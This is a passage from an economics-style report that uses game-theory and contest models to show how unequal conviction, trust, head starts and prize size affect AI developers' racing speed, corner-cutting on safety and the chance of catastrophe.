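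In the paper's illustrations, the hazard is 1, the discount rate is 0.1, and a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. If both firms stop, each gets a payoff worth 10 times its current profits. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 times, and a firm that stops alone while its rival races forever gets only 0.74 times. A firm that is sure its rival will never stop therefore races too, even though it would much rather they both stopped.

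With less certainty, the outcome depends on trust, which here means the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table applies the paper's formulas to an average delay of 2.

| Trust | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or nobody may ever stop |
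| Above 17.4% | Willing firms may still stop together, and they are unlikely to race forever if trust is well above the cutoff |

In the last row, the probability that two firms willing to stop still race forever is at most the square of the cutoff odds divided by the actual odds. If each firm thinks its rival is 50% likely to be willing to stop, the limit is 4.4%.

These cutoffs are low because the technology is so dangerous. With a hazard of 1, a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average, and two firms gain enormously by stopping together. If the hazard is 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the formulas imply that disaster is certain whenever trust is below 38%. A moderately dangerous technology can therefore require much more trust than an extremely dangerous one.

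Faster news about a rival's decision helps a firm that is thinking of stopping first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also tempts a firm that is supposed to stop at the same time as its rival to keep developing until it has proof that the rival has stopped, because the firm loses less by waiting for proof when news arrives faster. At a trust level of about 8%, stopping together is an equilibrium when the average delay is long. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, it is no longer an equilibrium, and firms race until disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

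In this model the firms are equally suspicious of each other, which makes the problem worse than it would be in a race with one convinced side. If only one firm is under suspicion and it is in fact willing to stop, it can prove this by stopping first, knowing that the other will follow. With an average delay of 2, stopping first is worth 3.24 to it, compared with 1.18 for racing forever, so suspicion alone need not lead to disaster. But if the suspected firm is determined never to stop, the cautious firm races too.

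A cautious firm with a clear lead could pause temporarily, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. But the firms in *Racing to Ruin* are level, so the danger stays the same if only one of them stops.

### A larger prize or a faster-growing one

The main objection to this case is that the size of the prize has no effect on the monopolist's stopping rule. If every profit is ten times larger, π′ and π both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. A firm in the invented example with profits of 10(1 + t) still stops at t = 19, because it has ten times as much to gain from going on but also ten times as much to lose in a disaster. This assumes that the firm has only those profits to lose. The laggard's decision to gamble does not depend on the size of the prize either, because e is a ratio.

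A bigger market can even make firms more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two manufacturers, greater capability lowers production costs. When demand is strong, the firms already earn large margins, so cutting costs further adds proportionally less to their profits. With a constant hazard of 0.5 and a market size of 5, they can go no further than 0.59 in equilibrium. By the paper's formula, this limit falls to 0.25 at a market size of 7. At a size of 9, they stop immediately.

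The belief that profits will keep growing with capability makes the convinced side take more risk. This is the difference between a = 1 and a = 2 in the invented example. A developer that thinks AI will decide the future may or may not hold this belief. If it thinks that the first system to reach a certain level will settle everything and that further progress will add little, it has a strong reason to reach that level and almost none to go beyond it. A developer that expects every improvement to bring another large gain will accept danger for much longer.

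A developer's belief about how much relative position matters can also add risk. In the example with market shares, doubling the prize changes nothing, but doubling how strongly shares depend on relative capability raises the upper limit from 3.5 to 4.7 and the cumulative risk at that limit from 78% to 94%. So a developer that expects even a small lead to win most of the market may go further when its rival is level with it, whatever the market is worth.

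The objection also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the most advanced system remains dangerous afterwards, a firm compares the growth in its profits with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. With a constant hazard, this ratio is zero, so neither firm in the invented example would ever stop. When the danger persists, a higher hazard at every level of capability would lead firms to develop for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect.

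## What a lopsided race is compared with

The two arguments can both be right about the same race because they compare it with different alternatives. The argument that the leader slows down compares it with a race between two convinced developers, before one loses interest. The argument that unequal beliefs cause recklessness compares it with a race between two unconvinced developers, before one comes to believe that winning is worth far more.

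A third comparison keeps the developers' average conviction fixed but spreads it unevenly among them. Only this comparison isolates the effect of disagreement. The other two make the race more lopsided but also change the total conviction, which would affect the race even if the developers agreed.

Which comparison to use depends on the practical question. The first is for someone who hears that a rival state has lost interest in AI. The second is for someone deciding whether to persuade a company that AI will decide the future. The third is for someone who wants to know whether two developers with opposite views are more dangerous than two with the same moderate view.

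### Two contests with unequal valuations

Economists have long studied unequal rivals using contests, games in which rivals compete for a prize by spending effort they cannot recover. Two standard contests show how much the choice of comparison matters. In both, side 1 values the prize at v₁ and side 2 values it at v₂, each side knows the other's valuation, and the two are equally capable.

The first is a lottery in which a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the sides spend x₁ and x₂, side 1's expected payoff is

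v₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

Side 1 keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The condition for side 2 is v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Dividing one by the other shows that the sides spend in proportion to their valuations, and substituting this back gives

x₁ = v₁²v₂/(v₁ + v₂)² and x₂ = v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)².

Total effort is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

The second contest is the all-pay auction, in which the side that spends more always wins and both sides lose what they spent. Neither side can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival would spend slightly more, so both choose at random. If v₁ is larger than v₂, the unconvinced side never spends more than v₂, so the convinced side can secure a payoff of about v₁ − v₂ by spending just over v₂. In equilibrium, the convinced side's average payoff is v₁ − v₂ and the unconvinced side's is zero.

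The convinced side has to randomize its spending so that the unconvinced side can't profit from spending any amount. If the unconvinced side spends x, it must win with probability x/v₂, so that its expected winnings equal x. The convinced side's spending is therefore uniform between 0 and v₂, with a mean of v₂/2. The unconvinced side has to make the convinced side indifferent between all these amounts, so it spends nothing with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise chooses uniformly between 0 and v₂. Its mean spending is v₂²/(2v₁).

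The next table gives the average effort in four cases.

| Valuations | Lottery: each side | Lottery: total | Auction: each side | Auction: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.5 |

In the lottery, the lopsided contest is more intense than one between two unconvinced sides and less intense than one between two convinced sides. Total effort is 0.8, compared with 1.25 if both sides had the average of the two valuations. The unconvinced side accounts for the whole drop, since the convinced side puts in 0.64, slightly more than the 0.625 it would put in if both had the average valuation.

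In the auction, the lopsided contest has the lowest total effort of the four. When one side's valuation rises from 1 to 4, the unconvinced side stays out three times in four, and the side with the higher valuation spends no more than before, so total effort falls. The higher side's spending doesn't rise because its average effort depends only on its rival's valuation, just as the leader's safety level in the race with known capabilities depended only on the laggard's stake.

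The case for recklessness therefore fails in the auction if recklessness means effort. Whether the auction or the lottery is the better guide depends largely on how much luck the race involves. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, reports that the auction's results can hold even with some luck. If the chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power, a power of 1 gives the lottery, and any power of 2 or more has an equilibrium with the same average spending as the auction.

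### Raising conviction and spreading it

Going from valuations of 1 and 1 to 4 and 1 changes both their sum and their ratio. *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions* (Yoon 2017) separates the two effects. Here, the first step changes the ratio while holding the sum at 2, which gives 1.6 and 0.4. The second step multiplies both valuations by 2.5, which gives 4 and 1.

In the auction, the first step lowers total effort from 1 to 0.25, and the second raises it to 0.625. In the lottery, the first step lowers it from 0.5 to 0.32, and the second raises it to 0.8. In both contests, uneven conviction reduces effort and greater conviction increases it. When only one side becomes convinced, the reduction outweighs the increase in the auction but not in the lottery.

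Yoon's first step holds the ordinary average of the valuations fixed, but other averages are possible. The lottery's total effort is half the harmonic mean of the valuations, which gives more weight to the smaller one. For valuations of 4 and 1, the harmonic mean is 1.6, so the contest produces as much effort as one in which both sides value the prize at 1.6. Someone who compares levels of conviction by ratio might instead start with both valuations at 2, then double one and halve the other. Total effort would fall from 1 to 0.8, a much smaller drop than the one from 1.25 to 0.8 when both valuations start at 2.5.

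### The discouragement effect

In the usual account of the discouragement effect, an underdog cuts its effort and the favourite then relaxes. This resembles the case for having a leader that slows down. Economists have mostly used the effect to argue for making contests more even, because the people who run contests usually want more effort, but someone worried about an AI race might prefer a less even one.

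Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, concluded that this account has no robust theoretical foundation when both sides choose their effort once and at the same time. They divided the common models into two kinds by how the difference between the players enters the model.

In the first kind, only the players' relative strength matters, so total effort stays the same if both become stronger by the same factor. One example is a lottery in which equal players each exert an effort of 0.25. If each unit of one player's effort counts four times as much as its rival's, both cut their effort to 0.16, as the usual account would predict. But Drugov and Ryvkin also construct a tournament in which total effort is t₁/t₂ + t₂/t₁, where t₁ and t₂ measure the players' strength. That sum is smallest when the players are equal, so any difference between them increases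 effort.

In the second kind, total effort changes when both players change together. Valuations belong here, since two convinced sides put in more effort than two unconvinced ones. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that total effort in such a model always depends on some average of the players' types. Whether inequality appears to discourage or encourage effort then depends on which average is held fixed, and they show that a suitable choice from the most commonly used family of averages can always produce either result. So a claim that unequal conviction discourages effort has no definite meaning unless it specifies that average.

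Their results also cast doubt on the claim that both sides reduce their effort. Among the widely used models that they know of, both players do so only in the lottery with unequal strength and an equivalent tournament. Typically, when otherwise equal players differ slightly, one raises its effort by about as much as the other lowers it.

The usual account holds only in part in the lottery with unequal valuations. When both sides value the prize at 1, each puts in an effort of 0.25. If one side becomes convinced the prize is worth 4, it would raise its effort to 0.75 if its rival did not react. But the rival cuts its effort to 0.16, and the convinced side then needs only 0.64. The rival's discouragement therefore removes only about a fifth of the convinced side's increase.

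Drugov and Ryvkin warn that even where the theory fails, psychology might still produce the effect in practice. Studies have found that athletes facing a superstar perform worse in some cases and better in others, and laboratory tests have their own complications.

A lead can also create a difference in conviction. Suppose the first side to win a certain number of rounds takes the prize. The side ahead values the next round more, because winning it brings the prize closer, while the side behind would at best draw level. Drugov and Ryvkin note that in some models of such races, a side that falls behind gives up entirely. In others, where losing the whole contest is costly and the players discount the future, it makes a last stand. They suspect that discouragement in these races also depends on the details of the model.

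### When the valuations are private

In both contests, each side knows exactly how much its rival wants the prize. Kirkegaard instead uses an all-pay auction in which each side knows only its own valuation. Each valuation comes from a distribution that runs from zero to an upper limit. The distributions have the same shape, but the convinced side's is stretched towards higher values.

If the sides start out equal and one becomes slightly more convinced, both spend more on average. Total effort rises by half as much as it would if both had become more convinced. When valuations are known, the same change leaves one side's effort unchanged and reduces the other's. Kirkegaard finds that any uncertainty about valuations, however small, reverses this result when the difference between the sides is small.

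When valuations are private and the unconvinced side draws one near the top of its range, it expects to win while bidding less than it thinks the prize is worth. A more convinced rival will often match that side's usual top bid, so the unconvinced side uses the margin to bid higher. It may bid less than before when its valuation is low. When the two sides' beliefs are nearly equal, the higher bids outweigh the lower ones.

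For large differences, the results are mixed. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges are set so that the averages match the four cases in the table. Yoon's formulas for this setup give the following totals.

| Average valuations | Total effort, known valuations | Total effort, private valuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
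| 4 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.98 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The lopsided auction is now more intense than the one between two unconvinced sides, as in the lottery. A fourfold difference discourages the unconvinced side, which puts in effort of 0.27, compared with 0.33 against an equal. It would put in more effort than against an equal only if its rival's average valuation were less than twice its own. As the gap widens, total effort keeps rising until the convinced side's valuation is about 12 times its rival's.

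Kirkegaard concludes that asymmetry does not necessarily dampen competition, while Yoon, using the same model, concludes that it tends to reduce spending. Their mathematical results are consistent, but they make different comparisons. Kirkegaard makes one side more convinced of the prize's value and leaves the other unchanged, while Yoon holds the sum of the two sides' valuations fixed. When the sum is fixed, a small departure from equality has no effect on total effort to a first approximation, as Kirkegaard also shows. Yoon finds that a slightly larger difference reduces total effort for many common distributions.

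### A head start has a different effect from conviction

The account of discouragement often does not distinguish the stronger side from the side that values the prize more. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel 2011) shows why it should. It uses a version of the all-pay auction in which a player's score is its effort plus its head start, and the highest score wins. Capability acts like the head start in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where cutting corners adds to whatever lead a team already has.

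In Siegel's comparison, a higher valuation or a larger head start makes a player more likely to win. A player with a higher valuation spends more than its rival, but a player with a head start spends less. If both sides value the prize at 1 and one has a head start of 0.3, Siegel's method gives average spending of 0.245 for the side ahead and 0.455 for the side behind, which has to make up the difference before it can win.

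The same method works when the sides differ in both valuation and head start. The next table again uses valuations of 4 and 1 and adds a head start of 0.3 for one side or the other.

| Who has the head start | Convinced side's effort | Unconvinced side's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| The convinced side | 0.245 | 0.114 | 0.359 |
| The unconvinced side | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.925 |

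Total effort is more than twice as high when the convinced side is behind as when it is ahead. The risk of disaster followed the same pattern in the race with known capabilities, although effort and corner-cutting are different. A prediction about "unequal" developers is therefore of little use unless it specifies which one leads.

A head start and a higher valuation can still affect effort differently when valuations are private. Seel and Wasser (2014) find that any head start lowers expected total effort in an auction where two players draw their valuations from the same uniform distribution. In Kirkegaard's auction, a slightly higher valuation for one side raises expected total effort. According to Kirkegaard (2008), in *Favoritism in Contests*, a handicap cannot simply undo a head start, because a handicap removes a percentage of a player's score while a head start adds a fixed amount.

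### Why corner-cutting is not effort

These results don't apply directly to AI, because corner-cutting differs from effort in who bears the harm and when. Effort is a burden only on the side that makes it, and that side bears it whether it wins or loses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's corner-cutting does it no harm unless it wins, when its carelessness may cause a disaster that harms everyone.

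In the lottery, an underdog becomes discouraged because it saves money by giving up, but a team with little chance of winning the AI race gains almost nothing by being careful. If its stake is 1, it is like a bidder in an ordinary sealed-bid auction, in which only the winner pays. The more safety the team gives up, the less winning would be worth to it, but if it loses the race, it is no worse off for having given up safety.

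In the AI race, a rival's choice also affects what a team gets if it loses, which is (1 − e) times the winner's safety level. A reckless rival therefore makes losing worse, even for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and this gives the unconvinced team a reason to cut corners too. In the lottery, an underdog that loses gets nothing, however hard its rival tried.

Some contest models do let effort change the prize. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, describe two lobbyists who give money to a candidate. Each donation makes the candidate more likely to be elected, so the candidate's favour becomes more valuable to whichever lobbyist wins it. In such contests, a player with higher costs and a lower valuation can end up better off than its rival. The AI race has a spillover too, but their theorems don't cover it, because they assume that effort is costly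 even for a player who loses and can change only the winner's reward.

The measure of harm also differs. Both sides' efforts in a contest use up resources, so it makes sense to add them together, whereas the danger in the AI race depends on how careless each team is and how likely it is to win.

Finally, contest results assume that the loser goes without the prize. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) reviews work on contests in which the winner can sell the prize afterwards. Resale moves the prize to whoever values it most, but it can increase the effort spent on winning. In the lottery with valuations of 4 and 1, suppose that an unconvinced winner would sell the prize for 2.5. The convinced side then loses only 2.5 by coming second, because it can buy the prize, and the unconvinced side gains 2.5 by winning. Both compete as if the prize were worth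 2.5, and total effort rises from 0.8 to 1.25. If the loser of a technology race could license the technology, an unconvinced developer might therefore compete hard for something it does not itself want much.

### Unequal stakes when nobody knows who is ahead

In the safety model, the case closest to these contests is the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. No team can then tell whether it is ahead or behind, so the teams differ only in their stakes. Armstrong and colleagues solved this case only for equal stakes. The calculation below extends it to two teams with different stakes. This calculation is new, so it should be rechecked before anyone relies on the exact figures.

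Let μ be 1, so that dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible capability gap. The convinced team chooses safety level s₁ and the unconvinced team chooses a higher level, s₂, with d = s₂ − s₁. The unconvinced team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than d, which happens with probability (1 − d)²/2. If either team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε(1 − d).

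Each team stops cutting when the gain from winning more often equals the danger it adds to the victories it would have had anyway. Suppose the convinced team has a stake of 1 and the other a stake of 0.5. The convinced team gains s₁ by winning instead of losing, and its condition is

(1 − d)s₁ = 1 − (1 − d)²/2.

The unconvinced team gains only s₂ − 0.5s₁. After dividing both sides by (1 − d), its condition is

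s₂ − 0.5s₁ = (1 − d)/2.

Since s₂ = s₁ + d, the second condition gives s₁ = 1 − 3d. Substituting this into the first gives 7d² − 10d + 1 = 0, and the solution that keeps both safety levels between 0 and 1 is d = 0.108. The convinced team therefore chooses a safety level of 0.675, and the other team chooses 0.784. The convinced team wins 60% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 0.60 × 0.325 + 0.40 × 0.216, or about 28%.

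| Stakes | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.68 and 0.78 | 28% |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 and 0 | 0.82 and 1 | 12% |

As in the lottery, the lopsided race is safer than a race between two convinced teams and riskier than one between two unconvinced teams. The risk drops from 50% to 28% if one of two convinced teams loses half its interest, and rises from zero to 28% if one of two unconvinced teams becomes convinced.

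The underdog in the lottery withdraws, but the unconvinced team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.78 when its rival becomes convinced. As long as it remains the more careful team, its best choice is s₂ = (1 + 2s₁)/3, so it gives up two points of safety for every three that its rival gives up. If it had kept its safety level at 1, the convinced team would have chosen 0.82 and the risk would have been 12%. The other 16 percentage points of risk come from the unconvinced team's cut and the convinced team's further cuts in response.

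In the last row, the second team does not care at all who wins. It takes full precautions, but the convinced team still cuts corners. If capabilities were known, a leader could take full precautions against a laggard that didn't care about winning, but here the convinced team doesn't know whether it leads. It thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it accepts some danger to improve its odds, even against a rival that isn't trying to beat it.

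Spreading the same average stake unevenly can make the race safer or more dangerous. Changing the stakes from 0.75 each to 1 and 0.5 lowers the risk from 33% to 28%, but changing them from 0.5 each to 1 and 0 raises it from 0% to 12%. In the second case, both teams already take full precautions when their stakes are equal, so the team whose stake falls to 0 cannot become more careful to offset the other. The comparison also depends on which average is used. If both teams instead had the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.5, about 0.67, the risk would be 25%, which is lower than the 28% of the lopsided race.

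These results depend on μ being small. If μ were 2 or more, capability would matter so much that both teams could take full precautions with any of these stakes.

When μ is 1, the risk also depends on which team changes its mind. If the stakes start at 1 and 0.5, lowering the unconvinced team's stake by 0.5 reduces the risk from 28% to 12%, while lowering the convinced team's stake by the same amount eliminates it.

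## Whether a larger prize justifies more risk, and for whom

So far, this report has used a single number for how much a developer wants to win. But a developer may come to value winning more because it expects more good from its own AI, because it fears its rival's AI more, or because it now thinks AI can do both more good and more harm. These beliefs justify different amounts of risk, and the third can justify taking less risk than before.

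### Three beliefs about winning

Let W be the value a developer puts on its own success, L the value it puts on a rival's success, and D the value it puts on a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set a disaster at 0 and a team's own success at 1. To convert any three values to that scale, subtract D from each and divide by W − D. A rival's success then becomes (L − D)/(W − D), which has to equal 1 − e, so

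e = (W − L)/(W − D).

The stake, e, is also the largest risk of disaster that a developer would accept to take victory away from a perfectly safe rival. Letting the rival win is worth L to the developer, while winning with a probability q of disaster is worth (1 − q)W + qD, which is more than L as long as q is below e.

| What the developer comes to believe | W | L | D | Stake, e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
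| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Winning is better | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| AI is more powerful for good and ill | 20 | 5 | −20 | 0.375 |
| Losing is worse | 10 | −5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All of these | 20 | −5 | −20 | 0.625 |

A larger prize has a limited effect on the stake. If W doubles again to 40, the stake rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and at 80 it is 0.94. It never reaches 1, because a larger prize also gives the developer more to lose in a disaster. Fear of a rival's victory, which lowers L, has no such limit. Each one-point fall in L raises the stake by the same amount, and once L is below D, the stake is above 1.

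Armstrong and his co-authors leave such stakes aside, but their reasoning still applies. With μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability each choose a safety level of 1/e, where e is the stake, or 1 (full precautions), whichever is lower. However large the prize, the teams take full precautions, since e stays below 1. If both hold the fearful belief in the table, they choose a safety level of 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33%. If L falls to −20, the stake is 3 and the chance of disaster is 67%.

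When capabilities are known, extra fear has no effect once the laggard's stake reaches 1, so a stake of 1.5 or 3 gives the same result as a stake of 1. At that point the leader's safety level is no higher than its lead, and the laggard can't overtake even by dropping every precaution.

### If a disaster leaves the prize intact

A larger prize has a limited effect only if the disaster destroys the prize, as it does in most of the models covered so far, including Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, the country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either country has hurried, both also lose a fixed amount c because of the danger, but they keep A and B.

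When both countries develop at the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the slower country's chance falls to x. Hurrying against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. It hurries whatever its rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With x = 0.3 and c = 10, this happens when being first is worth over 50 points more than being second. A large enough prize outweighs c, however bad c is.

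Suppose instead that hurrying adds a risk of a disaster that would leave both countries with nothing. If no disaster happens, a country that hurries wins 70% of the time instead of 50%. However large the prize, it would refuse an added risk of more than about 29%, because a 71% chance of avoiding disaster times a 70% chance of winning is about 50%, the same as its chance of winning without hurrying. A large enough prize can therefore justify any level of risk only if the winner would keep the prize after a disaster. This seems plausible for an accident that harms other people, but much less so for a loss of control over the AI.

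In the fixed-cost model, a country convinced that the prize is large can also lead its rival to hurry. Suppose one country thinks being first is worth 60 points more than being second, and the other thinks it is worth 40 more. The convinced country hurries whatever its rival does. The other would have kept to the normal pace if its rival had, but now it faces the same danger whether or not it hurries, so it hurries too.

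### If the alternative is that nobody builds AI

The stake compares winning with losing to a rival, but two developers considering a pause could also both decide not to build the AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, analyses this choice. If both pause, each gets 0. If one or both build, the winner's AI causes doom with probability q. If it doesn't, the winner gets W and the loser gets L.

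A side whose rival is pausing can expect (1 − q)W + qD from building. Since D is negative, it prefers to pause when

q > W/(W − D).

q has to be above 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, but only above 10% if doom is nine times as bad. The value of losing doesn't appear in the formula because nobody loses to a rival that has paused. The essay concludes that fear of a rival winning, however strong, can't by itself make a mutual pause unstable.

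But dread affects how sure each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose W = 10, D = −90 and q = 15%. A side that breaks a mutual pause then lowers its expected payoff by 5 points. A side that pauses while its rival builds lowers its expected payoff by 0.85(W − L)/2, because it gives up an even chance of winning. If L is −10, pausing is the better choice when a side is at least 63% sure that its rival will pause. If L is −50, the side must be at least 84% sure.

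A larger prize can remove the stable pause. With W = 20 and everything else the same, building against a paused rival is worth 3.5 points to the convinced side, so it builds. Its rival, still at W = 10, would have kept to the pause but now prefers to build too.

How large W is compared with D may also depend on who is deciding. The essay treats doom as far worse than winning is good. A commenter replied that building superintelligence quickly could let one person in charge live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a person might accept a risk that a government would not.

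### What a month of delay has to achieve

Most of these choices are between two options, but a laboratory can usually go a little faster or slower. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates how much a larger prize changes the speed a laboratory chooses. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

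A laboratory that finishes after T months expects

(probability that no catastrophe happens) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

Here r is the monthly discount rate, and B is what the laboratory is worth if it survives without winning. Winning adds the prize Π to B, and p is the chance of winning. A catastrophe started by any laboratory leaves them all with nothing. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by exp(κ). In Gan's main scenario κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

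Delay usually makes development safer in this scenario because safety research has more time to catch up. Gan measures this benefit as the fall in cumulative hazard, the total hazard over the whole period. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the benefit is above a certain level, called the hurdle, so a laboratory with a high hurdle is hard to slow down.

To find the hurdle, suppose that finishing a month earlier adds V to the cumulative hazard when everyone does it. One laboratory doing it alone adds only V/N. It gains r from having its payoff sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Setting the gain equal to the added danger gives

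V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three laboratories with r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 7.5 points.

| What drives the laboratories | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
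|---|---|---|---|
| All three forces | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Discounting and the hazard externality | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting alone, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of moving faster, including better odds of winning, were three times as large.

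The prize affects the hurdle only through π, which can't be more than 1. If κ stays the same, the chance of catastrophe is 49% when the prize equals B, 75% when it is three times B and 81% when it is nine times B. In the last case, the laboratories spend 95% of their computing power on capability, the most the model allows. Even an infinitely large prize could not raise the hurdle above 15.8%.

Fear of losing again differs from a larger prize, because it can raise the hurdle much more. Gan assumes that B is positive, but the same reasoning can apply to a laboratory that thinks losing would be worse than a catastrophe, provided that it still expects something better than a catastrophe on average. Suppose two level laboratories each value winning at 4, losing at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Their hurdle is 5.0%. If winning becomes ten times as valuable, the hurdle rises to 7.6%. If winning stays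 at 4 but the value of losing falls to −2, the hurdle rises to 23%.

A laboratory that thinks AI is more capable of both good and harm may be easier to slow down. In Gan's payoff, a catastrophe means only the loss of the laboratory's own business. If the laboratory also counts harm to everyone else, and that harm equals everything it expects to gain by surviving, its hurdle halves.

### How far the figures can be trusted

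The 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25% instead, the racing hurdle is 1.7%, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. At 75%, it is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

The contest's large share of the hurdle results partly from the model's calibration. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ so that the model produces this result. Discounting and the hazard externality can explain only 0.75 points of the hurdle, so the contest has to account for the rest. The assumed speed determines only the product of κ and π, so a small prize that depends strongly on speed would fit it as well as a large prize that depends weakly on speed.

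No value of κ fits if the dangerous stretch would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In a short race, slowing down adds months of exposure to a dangerous system, and these can cancel much of what safety research gains from the delay.

Laboratories in the model also choose one research share and keep to it. They can't react when a rival pulls ahead, and income from customers doesn't affect their choice. Gan notes that the results could change if laboratories could see who was ahead or change their strategies over time. The model is better suited to comparing how strongly different laboratories want to hurry than to predicting the speed of a real race.

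### Convinced leaders and convinced laggards

In Gan's results every laboratory sees the same prize, and when they all race they have the same chance of winning it. But the proofs contain a condition for any value of p, and this can be extended to a laboratory with its own prize Π. The extension and the figures below are new and do not appear in Gan's paper. The hurdle becomes

Nr + Nκ(1 − p)Πp/(Πp + B).

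The table applies this to one of two laboratories. An unconvinced laboratory thinks the prize is worth three times B, and a convinced one thinks it is worth thirty times B. The calculation holds the odds fixed.

| Position | Unconvinced, Π = 3B | Convinced, Π = 30B | Limit for an endless prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, p = 0.9 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Level, p = 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Behind, p = 0.1 | 3.6% | 10.6% | 14.0% |

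The convinced laggard has the highest hurdle of the six, partly because of the factor 1 − p, the chance of losing. This factor determines how much an extra month can improve a laboratory's odds relative to their current level. A laggard with a 10% chance of winning has much more room to improve than a leader with a 90% chance, whatever either thinks of the prize.

The fraction Πp/(Πp + B) is the prize's share of what the laboratory expects to have if there is no catastrophe. For the unconvinced laggard, this share is 23%. Most of what it expects is the ordinary business it will keep even if it loses the race, and hurrying puts that business at risk. For the convinced laggard, a one-in-ten chance of the prize is worth three times as much as the business, so the share is 75%. The leader's share was already 73% before it became convinced, so it can't rise by much.

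A hurdle of 10.6% is extreme for Gan's scenario. In a race between four laboratories that each see a prize of 3B, every laboratory also has a hurdle of 10.6%, and all four spend the full 95% on capability research. At a hurdle of 3.6%, the unconvinced laggard would spend between 3% and 8%.

These odds imply a very long lead, however. When κ is 0.075, a laboratory with a 10% chance of winning is 29 months behind. If the gap is one year, the laggard's chance is 29%. Its hurdle is then 5.5% if it is unconvinced and 10.1% if it is convinced, while the leader's is 3.5% if unconvinced and 4.6% if convinced. Conviction therefore adds about four times as many percentage points to the laggard's hurdle as to the leader's.

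The laggard's extra haste does more harm here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because every laboratory's work adds to the danger, even if that laboratory eventually loses. If a convinced laggard's haste also cuts the gap from 29 months to 12, an unconvinced leader's hurdle rises from 1.6% to 3.5%. If the laggard instead loses interest and drops back from 12 months to 29, the leader becomes much easier to slow down. This supports the case for an unconvinced rival, but only because the lead is larger. For a given lead, the leader's hurdle does not depend on what its rival thinks of the prize.

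A convinced laboratory that is almost certain to lose is less dangerous, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. With a 1% chance of winning, its hurdle is only 3.9%, because even a prize of 30B then adds little to its expected payoff. But the hurdle is highest at a 15% chance of winning for the convinced laboratory and at 33% for the unconvinced one, so a convinced laboratory keeps competing hard when it is much further behind.

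### Whether restraint by one laboratory slows the others

A leader that worries about a convinced laggard might slow down first and hope that the laggard follows, as competitors should in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model the result depends on the size of the prize. When laboratories are nearly level and one restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

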